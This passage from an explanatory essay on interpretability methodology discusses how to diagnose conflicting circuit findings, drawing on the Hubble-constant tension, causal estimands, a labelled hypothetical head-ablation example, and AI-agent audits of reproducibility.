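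Gueguen found it more informative to compare two nearly identical distance ladders. A ladder with red giant stars in place of Cepheids gave a Hubble constant of 69.8 km/s/Mpc. The two types of star gave matching distances for 28 galaxies, but not for the ten supernova galaxies that both ladders included, so astronomers knew where to look for an error. A conflict between methods with nothing in common could not have narrowed the search this way.

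Later measurements have weakened Gueguen's case that the conflict was only temporary. For *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025), specialists from competing groups voted on which methods to rely on before calculating anything, and agreed to publish whatever value came out. They got 73.50 ± 0.81, which is 7.1 standard errors above the latest early-universe value of 67.24. Leaving out either Cepheids or red giants barely changed the result. *TDCOSMO 2026* (Wong, 2026) reports a new measurement from bent light of 71.1 ± about 2.4, which is within two standard errors of both values. The cause of the conflict is still unknown, and Aarhus Cosmology's *The H0 Advent Calendar* (2026) is testing 24 proposed solutions.

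Averaging the two sides would have given about 70 and hidden the problem. The same goes for two conflicting circuits. If the analyses differ in search method, ablation, prompts and metric, the analysts should change one of these at a time until the results match.

### Five questions for a conflict

Before treating a conflict in interpretability as a real disagreement about the network, an analyst can ask the following questions in order.

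1. Did a method fail its controls? If so, the analyst should set its result aside, even if it supports the majority.
2. Do the methods estimate the same quantity? If they don't, both results may be correct.
3. Are the claims stated at the same level? Two circuits may share few edges but most of their components. The analyst should restate both claims at a level that both analyses can support.
4. Is the difference within sampling noise? If each search overlaps with its own reruns by only 0.5, an overlap of 0.5 between the two searches is not a conflict. Circuits that fall short of the proposed 0.8 bar for stability are a poor basis for any dispute about single edges.
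5. Could the network do the same thing by redundant routes, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads?

The order of the questions matters because calculating the noise in a gap between two numbers is pointless if they measure different things. If the conflict remains after all five questions, the analyst should report every explanation that is still possible, along with an experiment that could distinguish them. Sometimes no such experiment exists because the explanations are non-identifiable.

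### What each method estimates

Papers often leave the second question hard to answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every paper state its estimand, the exact quantity that would answer its question. It sorts claims using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, on which evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. For a model that refuses harmful requests, a claim on the lowest rung would be that certain activations predict whether it will refuse. A claim on the middle rung would be that changing those activations makes refusals more common on average. A claim on the top rung would be that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt that it answered.

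| Method | What the evidence supports | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The concept can be predicted from the activations | The network uses the concept |
| SAE | These directions reconstruct the activations sparsely | They are the only such set |
| Automatic description of a latent | The description predicts when the latent is active | The latent affects the output in that role |
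| Circuit ablation | This ablation changes behaviour on the tested prompts | No other circuit could do the task |
| Steering along a direction | Adding the direction shifts the output | The network normally computes with it |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable. The figure also depends on how strong a claim they read into verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and the original researchers may have meant something weaker. Two papers may therefore both use "encodes" even though their methods measured different things.

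Joshi and colleagues place claims that a component is necessary on the top rung, which they consider very hard to reach. That seems too pessimistic for single components, because an analyst can run the same prompt with and without ablating the component. The hard part is deciding what to hold fixed in the rest of the network.

### An invented conflict

Suppose three analysts study how a language model chooses between "are" and "is" after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". The correct verb's logit is higher than the incorrect verb's by 3.0 on average. The analysts disagree about whether attention head H is part of the mechanism.

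- Analyst A replaces H's output with its value from the matching singular sentence, but only along the direct route to the model's output. The logit difference falls by 0.90, and A concludes that H is part of the mechanism.
- Analyst B replaces H's output with an average over many sentences and lets the rest of the network respond. The logit difference falls by 0.10, and B concludes that H is not part of it.
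- Analyst C trains a probe that reads the subject's number from H's output with 96% accuracy, and sides with A.

Two of the three methods favour H, but C's result fails its control. When C's analysis is repeated on 200 randomized networks, 60 of the probes do at least as well as the original, so $p = 61/201 \approx 0.30$ and C's result no longer counts as evidence. The other two methods pass their controls. Replacing H's value with its value from another plural sentence changes A's result by only 0.02, and B's ablation detects a different head already known to matter.

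However, A and B measured different quantities. A's swap replaces the right number with the wrong one, while B's average only removes information. If H pushes equally hard in both directions, this difference alone should make A's figure about twice as large. A repeats the test with averages and gets 0.45, which still leaves a gap of 0.35. The measurements also differ in another way, since A measured only the direct effect while B measured what was left after the network had responded.

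Both claims concern one head, so they are at the same level. Each analyst used a separate sample of 100 prompts, and the effect had a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. Each average therefore has a standard error of 0.05, and the gap between the averages has a standard error of about 0.07. The gap is five times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to sampling noise.

Next, B looks for redundancy and finds a later head, J, that contributes more when H is missing. With J held at its normal value, ablating H lowers the logit difference by 0.43. Ablating J alone lowers it by 0.15, and ablating both lowers it by 0.60, far more than 0.25, the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone.

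A and B can now agree that H normally supplies about 15% of the logit difference and that J replaces most of this when H is missing. They still don't know why J responds. J may read H's output directly, or a component between the two heads may pass the signal on. Ablating only the edge from H to J would help decide between these explanations. Until someone does that, the paper should give both.

### Findings that weak methods miss

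An analyst who insists that methods agree can also throw out a real finding, much as the image processing in Wimsatt's example erased Deimos. Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. They seem the same when looked at, weighed or picked up, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

The same can happen with a narrow mechanism in a network. Suppose a head changes the logit difference by 2.0, but on only one prompt in fifty. Its average effect is 0.04, so a search with a cutoff of 0.10 will discard it whatever the seed.

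The size of the error depends on how weak the methods are. Suppose a sensitive test has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, and gives a positive result for a head with a prior probability of 0.2. Three weaker methods, each with a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, all give negatives. If their errors are independent, the odds that the head belongs are

$$0.25 \times \frac{0.8}{0.02} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.8}\right)^3 \approx 6.7,$$

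a probability of 0.87. The three negatives have lowered it only from 0.91, although a vote would have rejected the head by three to one.

This argument is easy to abuse, since anyone can call a method weak after it gives an unwelcome result. Analysts should therefore decide beforehand which methods ought to detect the mechanism, and test those methods on a planted mechanism of about the same size and rarity.

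### Findings that are useful without being unique

Some researchers think that many conflicts don't need resolving. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, the pragmatic view that Nanda and colleagues set out in 2025 is that researchers should choose measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal and judge interpretability by results on those tasks. On this view, if a finding lets people predict or control a model, it does not matter that another explanation would work equally well.

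Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is weak evidence about other situations unless the task rules out explanations that would succeed on it but fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on SAE latents that worked on the original data but failed when the data changed. Lan and colleagues add that even a claim like "it steers well" requires defining good steering and testing it in conditions that resemble real use.

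How unique a finding must be depends on what it will be used for. According to Joshi and colleagues, a researcher who only wants to separate two classes can tolerate any linear remixing of the features. Steering requires the right subspace, but not the right directions within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual elements. Two SAEs that divide the same subspace differently therefore conflict if the goal is to edit a fact, but may be equally good for steering. The pragmatic view is reasonable when the surviving explanations predict the same results everywhere the finding will be used, which researchers have to check.

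### Rerunning and auditing published work

Sometimes results conflict because one study's code contains a mistake. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that rerun the code of interpretability projects and check the results against the written claims. They tested 30 projects, 10 from human researchers and 20 from AI research agents.

More than 90% of the projects had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. The projects failed 60% of the individual checks on running the code and 27.3% of those on consistency. A failure did not necessarily mean that a finding was false, because a missing software package could count as one, and a check failed if any one of three runs failed it. The rates are also weak evidence about the published literature, because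 AI agents wrote two thirds of the projects.

The evaluators caught 67 of the 87 failures human experts had found, and 51 the experts had missed. One project's report gave a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well a circuit matched the model, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had used only a subset of the examples. When the evaluators were not allowed to run code, their agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%. This comparison is fairly rough, because the experts were three of the paper's own authors and only one of them reviewed each project.

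Lan and colleagues propose a longer-term system for auditing. Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform and draw guidelines from them. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption proved false, the software would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. This would complement Mahale's filing rule, which can block a statement that too few analyses support but cannot track what happens to the evidence afterwards. Lan and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality. They have not yet built a community of users, so it is unclear whether enough researchers would do the checking.

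### What a paper should disclose

Readers can work through a conflict only if both papers give them enough information. A paper that reports an interpretability finding should include:

- the exact claim, its level (edges, components, layers, behaviour or algorithm) and the quantity that the method estimates
- the assumptions behind any causal claim, in a section of their own, as Lin and Liu recommend
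- every specification the researchers tried, including those that failed or gave a different answer
- the controls, their results, and evidence that the method could have detected the effect if it were there
- how much the result changes with new prompts and seeds, and the number of runs
- any conflicting results, the explanations that survive, and an experiment that could separate them
- code and data that another person can run, with the rules for selecting examples.
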